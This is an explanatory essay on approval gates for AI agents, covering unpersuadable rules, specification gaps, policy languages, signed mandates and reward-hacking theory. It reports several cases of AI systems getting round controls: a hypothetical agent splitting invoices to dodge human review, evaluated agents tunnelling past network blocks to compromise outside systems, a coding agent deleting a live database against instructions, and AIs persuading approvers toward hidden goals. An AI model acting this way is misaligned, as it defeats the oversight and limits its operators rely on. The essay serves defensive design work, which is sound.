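# Automated approval gates that cannot be persuaded, and the gaps in their rules

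## Approval gates and the two ways a bad request gets through

An approval gate is a point where a person or a mechanism allows or refuses a requested action before it takes effect. Organisations used gates long before computers, for example by requiring a second signature on a purchase order. Companies now also put them in front of AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by running commands, reading files, sending messages and spending money. The requester is the person or AI system that wants the action approved, and the approver is a person who decides on the request.

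An AI that must ask before it acts can argue for its requests. If the AI is very persuasive, is it safer to have people or fixed rules decide?

Doubts about human gatekeepers go back at least to 2002. Some writers had suggested keeping a future AI on sealed hardware, where it could affect the world only through a text channel to its programmers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, replied that an AI more intelligent than any human would simply persuade someone to let it out: "Humans are not secure." He tested this by role-play in two private chats of at least two hours each. He played the AI, and the volunteer playing the gatekeeper would receive $10 in the first chat and $20 in the second for keeping the AI in. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible*, he counts the experiment among the seemingly impossible things he had managed to do. His argument has held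 up better than the experiment, which is weak evidence because he kept the conversations secret and a human played the AI. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

A bad request can get through an approval gate in two ways: the requester persuades the approver, or the request fits the wording of the rule but defeats its purpose. A fixed rule prevents the first, because no argument can change what a $500 spending limit allows. But the limit doesn't include the reason it was set, so a requester that can't argue can still look for a request that gets through the second way.

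### Three kinds of decider

A gate may leave the decision to a person, a fixed rule or an AI model. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a study of gates for AI agents that use software tools, defines a fixed-rule gate as a function of the tool's name, the details of the call and the current state of the database. The function returns "allow" or "reject" without using a language model. A cryptographic gate, which opens only for a valid digital signature or another mathematical proof, is just as mechanical. People still choose how such gates behave. In the study's implementation, for example, a gate whose code crashes lets the call through, because the designers did not want faulty gates to block good requests.

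A model-based reviewer is also automated, but it interprets a request much as a person would. The AI company Anthropic ran a shop with an AI manager, Claudius, and later added a second AI, Seymour, as a chief executive that had to approve Claudius's financial decisions. Seymour refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled. One can't call Seymour lax without knowing how many of the requests were reasonable, but it clearly did not work like a fixed rule.

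Working systems often mix the three. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent in which a fixed list approves harmless actions and a model reviews riskier ones. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in one session, the decision goes to the user. Passing a request from an automated gate to a person is called escalation.

### What makes a gate unpersuadable

Automation does not by itself protect a gate from argument. What matters is which inputs the decision uses. Suppose a request consists of an action *a* in a recorded situation *σ*, together with a message *m* in which the requester argues for it. A gate *g* is unpersuadable if

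*g*(*σ*, *a*, *m*) = *g*(*σ*, *a*, *m′*) for every pair of messages *m* and *m′*,

so that pleading, rewording or lying in the message never changes the answer. The simplest way to meet the condition is to keep *m* away from the decider altogether. A clerk who sees only an amount and a supplier's name, and checks both against a list, meets it as well as any program does. An AI reviewer that reads the requester's reasons may not.

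Companies commonly show those reasons to human reviewers on purpose. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advises giving the reviewer a description of the action, an impact assessment, the execution history and "the agent's reasoning". This is meant to help the reviewer decide quickly, and a reviewer with no explanation would often have to guess. AWS is stricter about machines. It warns elsewhere against relying on a language model to rate the risk of a request if the model has read the same untrusted content, and says fixed logic should make the final decision. If that warning is sound, it seems to apply to human reviewers too, unless people resist such content better than models do.

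Anthropic took the stricter course with its coding agent. The reviewer gets the user's messages and the agent's commands, but the software removes everything the agent wrote to justify its actions, so that the agent "can't talk the classifier into making a bad call". As a result, if the agent acts on a job number that the user never mentioned, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Anthropic also tried removing the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Because the agent still writes the commands, some text of its choosing always reaches the reviewer. This design is therefore more resistant to argument but does not quite meet the definition above.

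In *Same Facts, Different Decision*, Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026) proved a guarantee of this kind for a gate that contains an AI model. They studied models that return only a yes or no, an option or a score, and found that outsiders' comments could flip about a third of one commercial model's correct decisions without adding any facts. Their gate has the model decide without seeing those comments and uses that answer. Nothing the outsiders write can then affect the output, provided that the model gives identical answers to identical inputs and the software correctly labels who wrote each piece of text. The guarantee does not ensure that the decision is right. If the model errs without the comments, the gate passes the error on, and it also disregards an outsider who points out a real mistake.

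This depends on what counts as manipulation. Wang and colleagues count any change of decision as manipulation unless it comes from an authorised change in the facts, however true or well argued the comment was. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to ordinary speech by distinguishing rational persuasion, which uses sound argument, from manipulation, which misrepresents facts or plays on people's biases. Software can enforce the first definition by tracking where each piece of text came from. Applying the second requires someone to judge the argument, and a clever enough argument may fool them.

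### A payment rule and a split purchase

Suppose a company lets an AI agent buy supplies through a gate that pays any invoice of up to $500 from a listed supplier and sends larger ones to a person. To buy something that costs $2,000, the agent arranges for a listed supplier to send four invoices of $500 each, and the gate pays all four. The agent has avoided the human review that the company set the limit to ensure for large purchases, without having to argue for an exception.

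Human buyers do this too. NARA OIG's *Audit of NARA's Purchase Card Program* (2025) describes a cardholder at the US National Archives who had a limit of $5,000 per purchase and made two payments to the same merchant one minute apart, for $3,209.77 and $2,584.94. The payments totaled $5,794.71 and covered a single truck shipment under a single requisition. The audit lists this as a split purchase, which it defines as one that the cardholder divides to get around a threshold or a bidding requirement. *Part 13* of the US Federal Acquisition Regulation likewise forbids officials to break up a larger requirement "merely to" stay under a limit. Both the definition and the regulation depend on the buyer's motive, but a card limit checks only amounts. Even the fuller record leaves some doubt about the motive here, because the truck collected items from two locations.

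### The specification gap

The payment rule failed because its wording and its purpose gave different answers. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, put this into a form that covers any gate. They treat a policy as a function that takes a situation *σ* and an action *a* and returns "permit" or "deny". Two such policies are in play. The specified policy, π_spec, is what the written rules say. The required policy, π_req, is what the organisation actually needs. The gap between them is the set

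Gap(π_spec, π_req) = { (*σ*, *a*) : π_spec(*σ*, *a*) ≠ π_req(*σ*, *a*) }.

A specification gap exists if the two policies disagree on at least one combination of situation and action.

In the payment example, the situation can include what the company has already paid. Once three invoices for the same purchase have gone through, the written rule permits the fourth and the required policy denies it, so that pair belongs to the set. The first invoice is harder to classify because, when it arrives, nothing in the record distinguishes it from a legitimate $500 purchase. The fault appears only in the series. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem, which is that every action of an AI agent can pass its own check while the whole sequence breaks the policy. Split invoices are a mild case, because a gate that keeps a running total could detect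 them. Pandey and colleagues also prove that some violations appear only when one compares two runs of an agent, each acceptable on its own.

The two policies can disagree in either direction, and who is harmed depends on which. Choi and colleagues tested AI customer-service agents on written rules with known gaps, and the three types of gap they describe all lead the agent to refuse a good request. For example, an airline's insurance rule offers refunds for cancellations "given health or weather reasons". The agent read the two reasons as a complete list when they were meant as examples. After feedback from a developer, it read the rule more broadly and accepted a voluntary cancellation that did not qualify. It needed a second correction to distinguish unforeseen reasons from voluntary ones.

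A requester can exploit a gap in the rules only if it allows too much, and language models can introduce such gaps just as careless human authors can. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) documents model-written access rules that run without any error message but allow more than the stated policy does, because the model dropped a qualifier such as "for their team". When the policy was meant to forbid something, a model that wrote the rule in a single attempt got the prohibition wrong in 62.5% of cases.

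The formal definition depends on π_req, which nobody has written down. If an organisation had, it would install that as the rule. Choi and colleagues took their π_req from the answer key of an existing benchmark, at points where the key contradicted the benchmark's policy documents. Others had treated those contradictions as mistakes in the key. So the formula defines a gap exactly, but people still have to decide, case by case, what the rule was for.

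### Three errors

A manipulated approval is a bad request that goes through because the requester misled or persuaded the approver. In the payment example, the agent sends a clerk a single invoice for $2,000 and falsely adds that the manager has already agreed, and the clerk signs. Literal compliance means meeting the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose, as the four invoices do. A wrongful refusal is a good request that the gate blocks. For example, a listed supplier bills $520 for an urgent repair that the company would gladly pay for, but the repair has to wait if the gate has no way to escalate the request. No argument can change the decision of an unpersuadable gate, and since that includes true arguments, wrongful refusals tend to be more likely.

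Engineers usually measure a gate's errors with two rates, the share of bad actions it lets through and the share of good actions it blocks. Anthropic reports on its reviewer this way. The first rate combines manipulated approvals with literal compliance, although the two need different remedies. Withholding the requester's arguments doesn't prevent split invoices, which call for a better-drafted limit, and that limit won't help a clerk who believes a lie.

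People also approve bad requests through simple lapses. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine permission prompts. Only 13.6% refused it, while the company's model-based reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Habit seems a likelier explanation than persuasion, since testers refused less often the more prompts they had already seen. Comparing people with rules only on persuasion would therefore make people look more reliable than they are.

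### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal proofs, such as the one by Wang and colleagues, can establish what holds for every possible request, but only under their assumptions, and they don't show how often persuasion works, as experiments on people can. Wachowiak and colleagues had 120 participants make decisions in conversation with an AI, including how much file access to give a coding agent. When the AI had a hidden goal and participants had no warning, their decisions matched that goal 65.4% of the time. The participants came from an online panel and had little to lose. A trained approver with real money at risk might do better, or might do worse late in a long day of requests.

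Tests of AI agents against automatic checks show whether a capable requester finds the gaps in a rule, and trials of gates measure what a rule prevents and what drawbacks it has. Both depend heavily on the choice of tasks. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, one of the four gates accounted for most of the improvement, so a different mix of tasks could have given a very different result. A larger problem is that, according to the 2026 survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, every enforcement paper it covers assumes that a trustworthy author has specified the policy correctly, and none studies what happens when the policy is wrong. A gate that correctly enforces a flawed policy, such as one that allows all four invoices to be paid, can therefore still score perfectly.

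Deployed systems provide many real requests, but someone has to judge afterwards which approvals were mistakes, often the company that sells the system. Records from finance and tax law go back furthest and involve people with strong reasons to look for gaps in the rules, but they contain only the evasions that somebody caught, and the requesters are human.

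## How rule-based and cryptographic gates reach a decision

A rule-based gate can stop only the actions that pass through it, so the system must check every request against its policy. Security engineers call this requirement complete mediation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, applies it to AI agents by treating the model as untrusted and putting the check outside the model.

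Some developers write the rule into the model's instructions instead. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement, because the model may not comply. In July 2025, a coding agent on the platform Replit erased a live database holding records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, although its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture, points out that this instruction was only text, while the agent's credentials worked on the live database. A gate on the database could have refused the command however the agent interpreted its instructions.

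### From a command to an answer

The earlier payment rule allows invoices of up to $500 from listed suppliers. When the agent tries to pay, software intercepts the attempt before any money moves. Baracaldo describes the usual layout, in which one component intercepts the action, another decides whether to allow it, and a separate store holds the policies. This separation lets an organisation change a rule without rewriting the application.

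Interception is hard because an agent can often achieve the same effect by several routes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code, which asked the user before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses but ran one common network command without asking. An attacker could use hidden instructions to make the agent send out secrets with that command. In a more serious incident, agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation were blocked from making direct network connections, but they got around the restriction through a shared service for downloading software, which could make connections for them. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

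The intercepted attempt must then take a fixed form, such as the name of the action with an amount, a supplier and an invoice number. An attempt in the right form can still fail. In the lecture's example, the software separately checks whether the named course and students exist, whether the agent may publish grades at all, and whether a person has approved these particular grades.

Next, the gate tests the request against recorded facts. The airline gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* look up a reservation to see whether the customer may cancel it, or whether the agent is trying to change the number of passengers. A gate can also check that the agent read a record before writing to it. It then lets the call through or rejects it with a reason, which the agent can use to correct the request. The whole procedure is a function:

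*g*(action, arguments, state) → {allow, reject}

"Arguments" here means the details of the call, such as the amount, not the requester's reasons. The gate does not receive the message *m* from the earlier definition of an unpersuadable gate, so it meets that definition. *Metis* (Yu, 2026), which describes control software for AI agents, adds "ask" as a possible answer, which sends the request to the user.

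This guarantee covers only the message. The requester still chooses the details of the call and may be able to change the records. A purchasing agent that can edit the list of approved suppliers can get any supplier past the gate, so the list needs as much protection as the gate's code.

The records must also cover everything that counts towards a limit. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), describes an agent with permission to buy one item that delegates the job to two other agents, each allowed to buy one. Each stays within its own limit, but together they buy two. The gate can prevent this by checking and reserving the remaining quantity on a shared record in a single indivisible step, so that two agents can't both claim the last item. A retry can also exceed the limit if the first purchase went through but its confirmation was lost. Ordinary software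 handles this by giving every attempt at the same purchase the same identifier. But an AI agent may respond to the delay by switching tools or splitting the order, and its new attempt then lacks the original identifier.

Some rules don't fit this form. *PROBE* (2026) simulates a flight-booking service with 20 written policies, 16 of which became fixed tests on the agent's calls, its replies and the database. During training, the other four needed a language model to judge, for example, whether the agent had obtained explicit confirmation or disclosed internal pricing. The researchers designed the policies and their tests together, so an ordinary company rule book probably has a larger share of rules that need judgment.

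### When no rule applies, or two do

No written policy mentions every possible action. Under default deny, the gate refuses any action that no rule expressly permits. If the policy's author forgot to permit a legitimate action, the gate wrongly refuses it, and someone will probably complain. If the gate allowed unlisted actions by default, a forgotten case could go unnoticed until somebody exploited it. But default deny does not correct a rule that permits too much, such as the one that let the four $500 invoices through.

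Engineers often write such rules in special policy languages. Two well-known ones are Cedar, which Amazon developed, and Rego, which belongs to an open-source program called Open Policy Agent. In Cedar, a simple version of the payment policy could look like this:

```
permit (principal == Agent::"buyer", action == Action::"payInvoice", resource)
when { resource.amount <= 500 && resource.supplierListed };

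forbid (principal, action == Action::"payInvoice", resource)
when { resource.supplierSuspended };
```

The "permit" rule lets the buying agent pay an invoice of up to $500 from a listed supplier, and the "forbid" rule stops anyone from paying a suspended one. Cedar refuses requests by default, and a matching "forbid" always overrides a matching "permit", whatever their order. Rego lets the policy's author choose the default and which rule takes precedence, which allows more elaborate policies but also lets the author get these basics wrong. *AutoCedar* (2026), a paper on generating Cedar rules automatically, cites Amazon's adoption of Cedar for AgentCore, its service for running AI agents.

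Other systems run their checks in a ranked order. Yu's software first checks whether the user has put the agent in planning mode, so that an old permission can't authorise a change while the agent is only supposed to plan. It then runs checks that no setting can switch off, including one on reading secrets. Next it applies the user's own rules, using authority and recency to decide which one prevails, and then the limits on which folders the agent may touch. The general setting for the session decides any remaining cases. The order is part of the policy, because changing it can change the answer.

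A ranking can still produce a bad result if nobody foresaw the conflict. Baracaldo's example is an agent that must not send emails but must alert an emergency contact if a user is in danger of self-harm. Hospitals handle one such conflict with "break-the-glass" rules, which let an emergency doctor open the chart of a patient who is normally under someone else's care.

Designers also have to decide what happens when the gate breaks. A gate that fails closed refuses everything until someone repairs it, and one that fails open lets requests through. UT Austin's lecture recommends failing closed and adds that an operator's absence never counts as permission. Yu's software fails open in one documented case. If the user has chosen to bypass most permission checks and the model that screens the remaining commands fails, those commands go through, although the fixed checks still apply. Cedar ignores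 any rule that produces an error, so a "forbid" rule that produces one doesn't block the request. If a gate fails open, a requester who can crash it can get a request through without persuading anyone or satisfying the rules.

### What a signature proves

A cryptographic gate uses a mathematical check instead of, or in addition to, the test on recorded facts. The most common kind uses digital signatures. A signer has a secret private key *sk* and a public key *pk*, which anyone may know. To approve some data *d*, the signer computes a signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *d*). The gate then computes Verify(*pk*, *d*, *s*), which returns "valid" or "invalid". The result depends only on these three inputs, so persuasion can't change it. If anyone alters a single character of *d*, the signature becomes invalid, and there is no known practical way to forge one without the private key.

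A valid signature shows only that somebody used the key on *d*, not that the holder read *d*, understood it or had true information about it. If the clerk signs the $2,000 invoice because the agent lied about the manager's consent, the signature is still valid. So even though the gate can't be persuaded, a requester can influence the approval by persuading the clerk.

Organisations often respond by requiring several signatures. In *k*-of-*n* approval, the gate opens when at least *k* of *n* named people have signed the same data. How much this helps depends on how the signers go wrong. Suppose a misleading request deceives each signer with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it collects enough signatures is

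P = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), summed over *j* from *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* signers out of *n*. With *p* = 0.2, a two-of-three rule cuts the risk from 20% to 10.4%, and three-of-five cuts it to 5.8%. But if the requester is persuasive enough to deceive each signer 60% of the time, two-of-three raises the risk to 64.8%, which is worse than relying on one person. Requiring all three signatures would bring it down to 21.6%, at the price that one absent signer blocks every request.

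The assumption of independence is also optimistic. Colleagues who read the same false explanation or see the same falsified screen, as has happened in cryptocurrency thefts, are likely to make the same mistake. If they always err together, the risk returns to *p*, however many signatures the gate requires.

A time lock makes the gate wait, say for 48 hours after the last signature, and usually lets named people cancel in the meantime. It guarantees that nothing happens early, provided the clock is right. The delay gives a deceived signer time to discover the deception, but if nobody checks the payment again, it still goes out when the wait ends. Urgent, legitimate payments have to wait as long as any other.

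The coded locks on American nuclear weapons, known as permissive action links, are a much older gate of this general type. The United States began fitting them in the early 1960s, when it had stationed many weapons in Europe and worried that someone might use one without the president's authority. A crew without the code can't arm the weapon, however convinced its members are that they should. The lock does not test whether the order to release the code was sensible, or whether the president had accurate information about an attack. Unlike a signature, a secret code also isn't tied to a particular order, so anyone who learns it can use it for a purpose its holder never approved.

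### Binding an approval to its content

An approver who agrees to something vague, such as "fix the grades and notify everyone", leaves the requester to fill in the details. UT Austin's lecture shows how to prevent this. The agent first prepares an exact description of what it will do. For a make-up quiz, this includes the course, the student, the opening and closing times, a fingerprint of the questions and the condition that nobody has yet attempted the quiz. Software then computes a digest of the description, a short string that in practice changes whenever the description does.

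The person's approval contains that digest, the approver's identity, an expiry time of 15 minutes and a random number that the gate accepts only once, so the agent can't reuse the approval. Just before acting, the gate recomputes the digest and checks the conditions again. If a teacher approves the publication of grades for 120 students and one score then changes, the digests no longer match and the agent must ask again. But if the score was already wrong when the teacher approved it, the gate still publishes it.

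Restrictions can also disappear after a correct approval. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice, and the policy records this correctly. The system then issues the agent a credential for sending mail in general. The mail service checks that the credential is genuine, which it is, and the agent can now send anything to anyone. The survey's condition for avoiding this is

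α(ℰ(M(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧.

*P* is the approved policy, and M(*P*) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. ℰ gives every effect those controls allow, α describes these effects in the policy's terms, and ⟦*P*⟧ is what the policy allows. In the example, mail to Bob is on the left side but not the right. Software can test the condition only if the policy and the effects of each tool are written in a suitably simple formal language, α leaves out no possible effect, and the agent has no unchecked route to the outside.

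### Signed purchase mandates for AI agents

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, uses several of these techniques to let AI agents shop. It relies on mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, when the user is present for a purchase, the merchant first signs the final checkout. The shopping agent then puts the checkout into a mandate, and a "trusted surface", a screen that must run without an AI model, shows the mandate to the user to sign. The mandate contains a digest of the merchant's checkout, so changing the basket later invalidates the mandate. Merchants may use AI to communicate, but they must verify mandates with ordinary deterministic code.

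If the user will be absent, they sign an "open" mandate that sets conditions and names the agent's public key. When the agent finds something suitable, it signs a "closed" mandate for that purchase, which the merchant checks against each condition. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. A fixed test can easily enforce the price limit, but "close to the main stage" has to be translated into something like a list of seating sections, and a poor list would create a specification gap. The merchant can call the user back if the request is too unclear to fulfil.

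The protocol's specification states that these conditions let a verifier check that a purchase matches "the User's intent". *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis, requires merchants to enforce the signed conditions but does not assume that the conditions express what the user wanted. This caution seems right because the shopping agent writes the mandate's content, as AP2's *Checkout Mandate* explains. The trusted surface ensures that the user sees what they sign, but it can't ensure that the agent gave honest advice beforehand about which conditions to accept.

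The specification also forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate unless the merchant or payment firm has rejected the previous one. This rule is meant to prevent several purchases on the same authority, but it relies on the agent to comply, and the other checks treat the agent as a possible attacker. A gate that enforced the rule would need a record of used mandates that all the merchants and payment firms could consult, much like Zhou and Zhang's shared purchase limit.

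AP2 is still developing. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for passwordless login. Version 0.2 added support for purchases made in the user's absence. A FIDO Alliance group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is now developing the alliance's own specifications, starting from contributions by Google and Mastercard. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (September 2026), the alliance's chief executive still listed cryptographic checks of an agent's authority by merchants and banks among the work to be done. AP2 mandates are also an optional part of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP). According to UCP, they apply only if both the shop and the shopping platform support them.

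### Turning intentions into enforceable policy

All these gates depend on someone stating the policy exactly. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) states, "If the policy permits an unsafe action, it will be permitted." Its gate enforces rules written in Datalog, a simple logic language. People can write the rules themselves or have a language model translate them from plain English. The translation isn't guaranteed to be correct, so the developers check that at least one formal rule covers each requirement. This check is better at catching a missing rule than a subtly wrong one.

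Such subtle errors are hard to detect automatically. In an example from *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), a sentence lets a user see only a patient's medical identifier, but a model turns it into a rule that opens the whole record. The rule is well formed and contradicts no other rule. The developers of an earlier translation system planted such errors in correct policies, and their five automatic tests caught only 9.2% of them. The newer system limits the model to filling in an intermediate form, which a conventional program converts into the final policy. This removes one source of error, but the model can still misread the sentence.

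*Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026) also lets a model translate access requests, but keeps translation separate from authorisation to limit the harm a mistranslation can do. Some designs mix the two steps. According to *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into gates and checks them before use, a system called VeriGuard verifies its policy code in advance but uses a language model during operation to match the agent's data to the policy's terms. An error by that model can give even flawless code the wrong facts.

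*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says that proving a translation correct would require showing that the written text and the formal policy agree on every decision in every situation the system can reach. In the notation of the previous section, the gap between them would be empty. Nobody can check this directly, because the text is ambiguous. For example, a rule against sharing "sensitive" data has no definite meaning until someone lists what is sensitive. Any automatic judge of whether the text and the policy agree can also be wrong. The paper therefore proposes narrower goals, such as restricting how people may phrase policies and finding an upper limit on how far a translation can differ from the text. Even a perfect translation would carry over any mistake in the original text.

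Proofs are also missing for the software that enforces the formal policy. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems that let users set an AI agent's permissions. Eleven had formally grounded rules and twelve enforced their rules deterministically, but none had a proof that its enforcement code was correct. Michael and Roesner think such proofs are worth the effort because this code is a small part of any agent. That makes it a more promising target for proof than the translation, for which researchers don't yet have a checkable criterion.

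*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and identifies two main unresolved gaps: enforcement while the agent is running, and "aggregation bounds", or limits on what separately permitted actions can add up to.

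## Theoretical reasons why fixed rules leave gaps

A more careful author might have foreseen the four $500 invoices, but economists, legal scholars and computer scientists have given reasons to doubt that enough care would close every gap of this kind. Their results are narrower than they may sound, and none proves that a particular gate has a gap a requester can use.

### Contracts that cannot cover every case

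Ideally, an employer would sign a complete contingent contract, which specifies what the worker receives for every action in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares such contracts with the goals that designers give to AI systems and argues that it is routinely impossible to make either complete. Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

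Contracts have gaps for several reasons. People can't think of every situation, and working out the right answer for each one they do foresee may take more effort than avoiding the occasional mistake is worth. Some facts can't go into a contract because no court could verify them. People also leave gaps on purpose when they expect to know more later. For an approval gate, unverifiable facts seem the most serious problem, because better drafting doesn't help. The payment rule's author could have anticipated split purchases, but no wording would let the gate check why a buyer asked for four invoices.

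Incomplete contracts still work fairly well between people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss the example of a robot that is rewarded only for moving boxes across a room, and so knocks over a vase in its path. A human worker on the same terms would walk around the vase, because she knows that her employer, a court or her own conscience may hold her to unwritten terms. A rule-based gate applies only the written terms. A company can add a person to supply the unwritten ones, but the requester could then try to persuade that person.

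Adding a test can even make matters worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that strong rewards for the measurable part of a job can draw effort away from the rest. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. A company that rewarded its purchasing agent for every request that passed the gate would create a similar incentive.

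This argument rests on long experience with contracts, not on a proof. It also concerns instructions that must produce good behavior in every situation, whereas a gate can refuse any request its author did not foresee, or pass it to a person. Gaps in the rules of such a gate cause wrongful refusals and delays more often than bad approvals. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect that a written rule will be wrong somewhere, but not that it will approve something it should refuse.

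### Settling the answer in advance or afterwards

Legal scholars distinguish rules, whose content lawmakers decide before anyone acts, from standards, whose content a judge decides afterwards. A $500 limit is a rule, and "spend no more than is reasonable" is a standard. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret, both for people deciding how to act and for the judge who later applies them.

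Suppose a company spends $6,000 of staff time writing a purchasing rule that costs almost nothing to apply. Under a standard, a person would judge each purchase, using $20 of staff time. The rule pays for itself after 300 purchases, which would take 150 years for a type of purchase that comes up twice a year. On these figures, the company should write rules for common requests and leave rare ones to a person, which is roughly what escalation does.

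Kaplow also separates the timing of a decision from its level of detail, since a rule can contain many exceptions and a standard can be crude. When a rule allows or forbids too much, it may be because the rule is too simple, not because it was fixed in advance. This makes the lesson from contracts less pessimistic, at least for gaps that a rule's author could foresee and a gate could check for.

A requester who looks for gaps changes this calculation, however. A company can reasonably ignore an unusual case only while it stays rare, and once an agent finds that split invoices avoid review, it may use them for every large purchase. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to act in line with a rule than with a standard when the rule's requirements are easier to learn. Knowing the exact limit helps honest buyers stay within it, but it also shows dishonest buyers what they can do without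 breaking it.

### When a measure and a purpose disagree

A related problem arises in reinforcement learning, which trains an AI system by giving it numerical rewards for its actions. Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they use a substitute called a proxy reward. In reward hacking, the system scores well on the proxy but badly on the true goal. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues asked when a proxy makes reward hacking impossible.

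Let π be a strategy, meaning a full description of how the system acts in every state. (Researchers call this a "policy", but here that word refers to an organisation's rules.) Let J_true(π) and J_proxy(π) be the total rewards that the strategy earns on average. A proxy is hackable on a set of strategies if the set contains two strategies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′).

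If there is no such pair, the proxy is unhackable, and a change that raises the proxy reward can never lower the true one.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. Suppose the proxy gives 1 point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. This proxy is hackable because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (1 point against 0), although it is worth less to the owner (1 against 2). A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because a higher score requires cleaning at least one more of those two rooms, which makes up for any loss from leaving the kitchen dirty.

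That second proxy is safe only if the robot always cleans a given room or never does. If the robot can also act at random, the proxy becomes hackable. A robot that cleans only the attic, with a probability of 10%, earns 0.1 proxy points on average and is worth 0.1 to the owner. One that always cleans only the kitchen earns no proxy points but is worth 1. The proxy therefore ranks the nearly idle robot higher.

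The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalizes this to all environments with finitely many states and actions where the reward depends only on the current step. Suppose the set of available strategies contains an open set, which roughly means some strategy together with every slight change in its probabilities. Then any two reward functions that are unhackable on the available strategies, and that don't give them all the same score, must rank them in the same order. A useful proxy is therefore unhackable only if it agrees with the true reward on every comparison.

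Average reward is a linear function of how often the system takes each action in each state. If the system can vary those frequencies slightly in every direction, and the proxy and true rewards don't increase in exactly the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other. Limiting the system to strategies that score close to the best on the proxy doesn't prevent this, because around some of these strategies the frequencies can still vary slightly in every direction.

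For a finite list of strategies, Skalse and colleagues proved the more hopeful result that there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail by showing that this can fail if the frequencies of all the strategies lie on a single line. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a designer will choose such a proxy, as the robot rewarded only for the attic shows.

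These theorems are about reward functions, so they don't apply directly to gates. They matter most if developers train an agent to get its requests approved, because approval then becomes the proxy reward. They also partly support the use of gates. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must limit either the available strategies or the optimisation to prevent reward hacking, and a gate limits the strategies by blocking actions. But the agent can still choose badly among the actions the gate allows.

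The definition is also very strict, since a single misranked pair makes a proxy hackable, even if the harm is tiny or the system would never find the strategy. Skalse and colleagues write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a weaker definition, under which hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below that of a baseline, such as typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a theorem that rules out hacking in this weaker sense for the reward functions it repairs. Serious harm may therefore be avoidable even if some disagreement between a measure and its purpose is not. Experiments are needed to measure how often AI systems exploit such disagreements.

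### Purposes that a monitor cannot enforce

A gate may be unable to enforce a purpose even when it is stated exactly. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studied mechanisms that monitor a program one step at a time and stop it when it is about to break a policy. Such a monitor has information only about what has happened so far in one run, not about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

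Schneider derived three conditions that a policy must meet for a monitor to enforce it. Whether a run is acceptable must depend on that run alone. If a partial run is unacceptable, no continuation may make it acceptable. Every unacceptable run must become unacceptable after a finite number of steps. Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, because they require that some definite bad thing never happens. A spending cap is a safety property, since the bad thing is a payment that exceeds the cap. Basin (2012) notes that access rules based on past actions are generally safety properties too.

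Many ordinary purposes have no definite point of failure. A customer who pays for a service wants to receive it, but the seller might always deliver later, so a monitor can never detect a violation of a policy that requires delivery. It can stop the seller from doing anything else after taking the money, but it can't make the seller deliver. A deadline creates a definite point of failure, but a monitor can't keep the deadline from passing.

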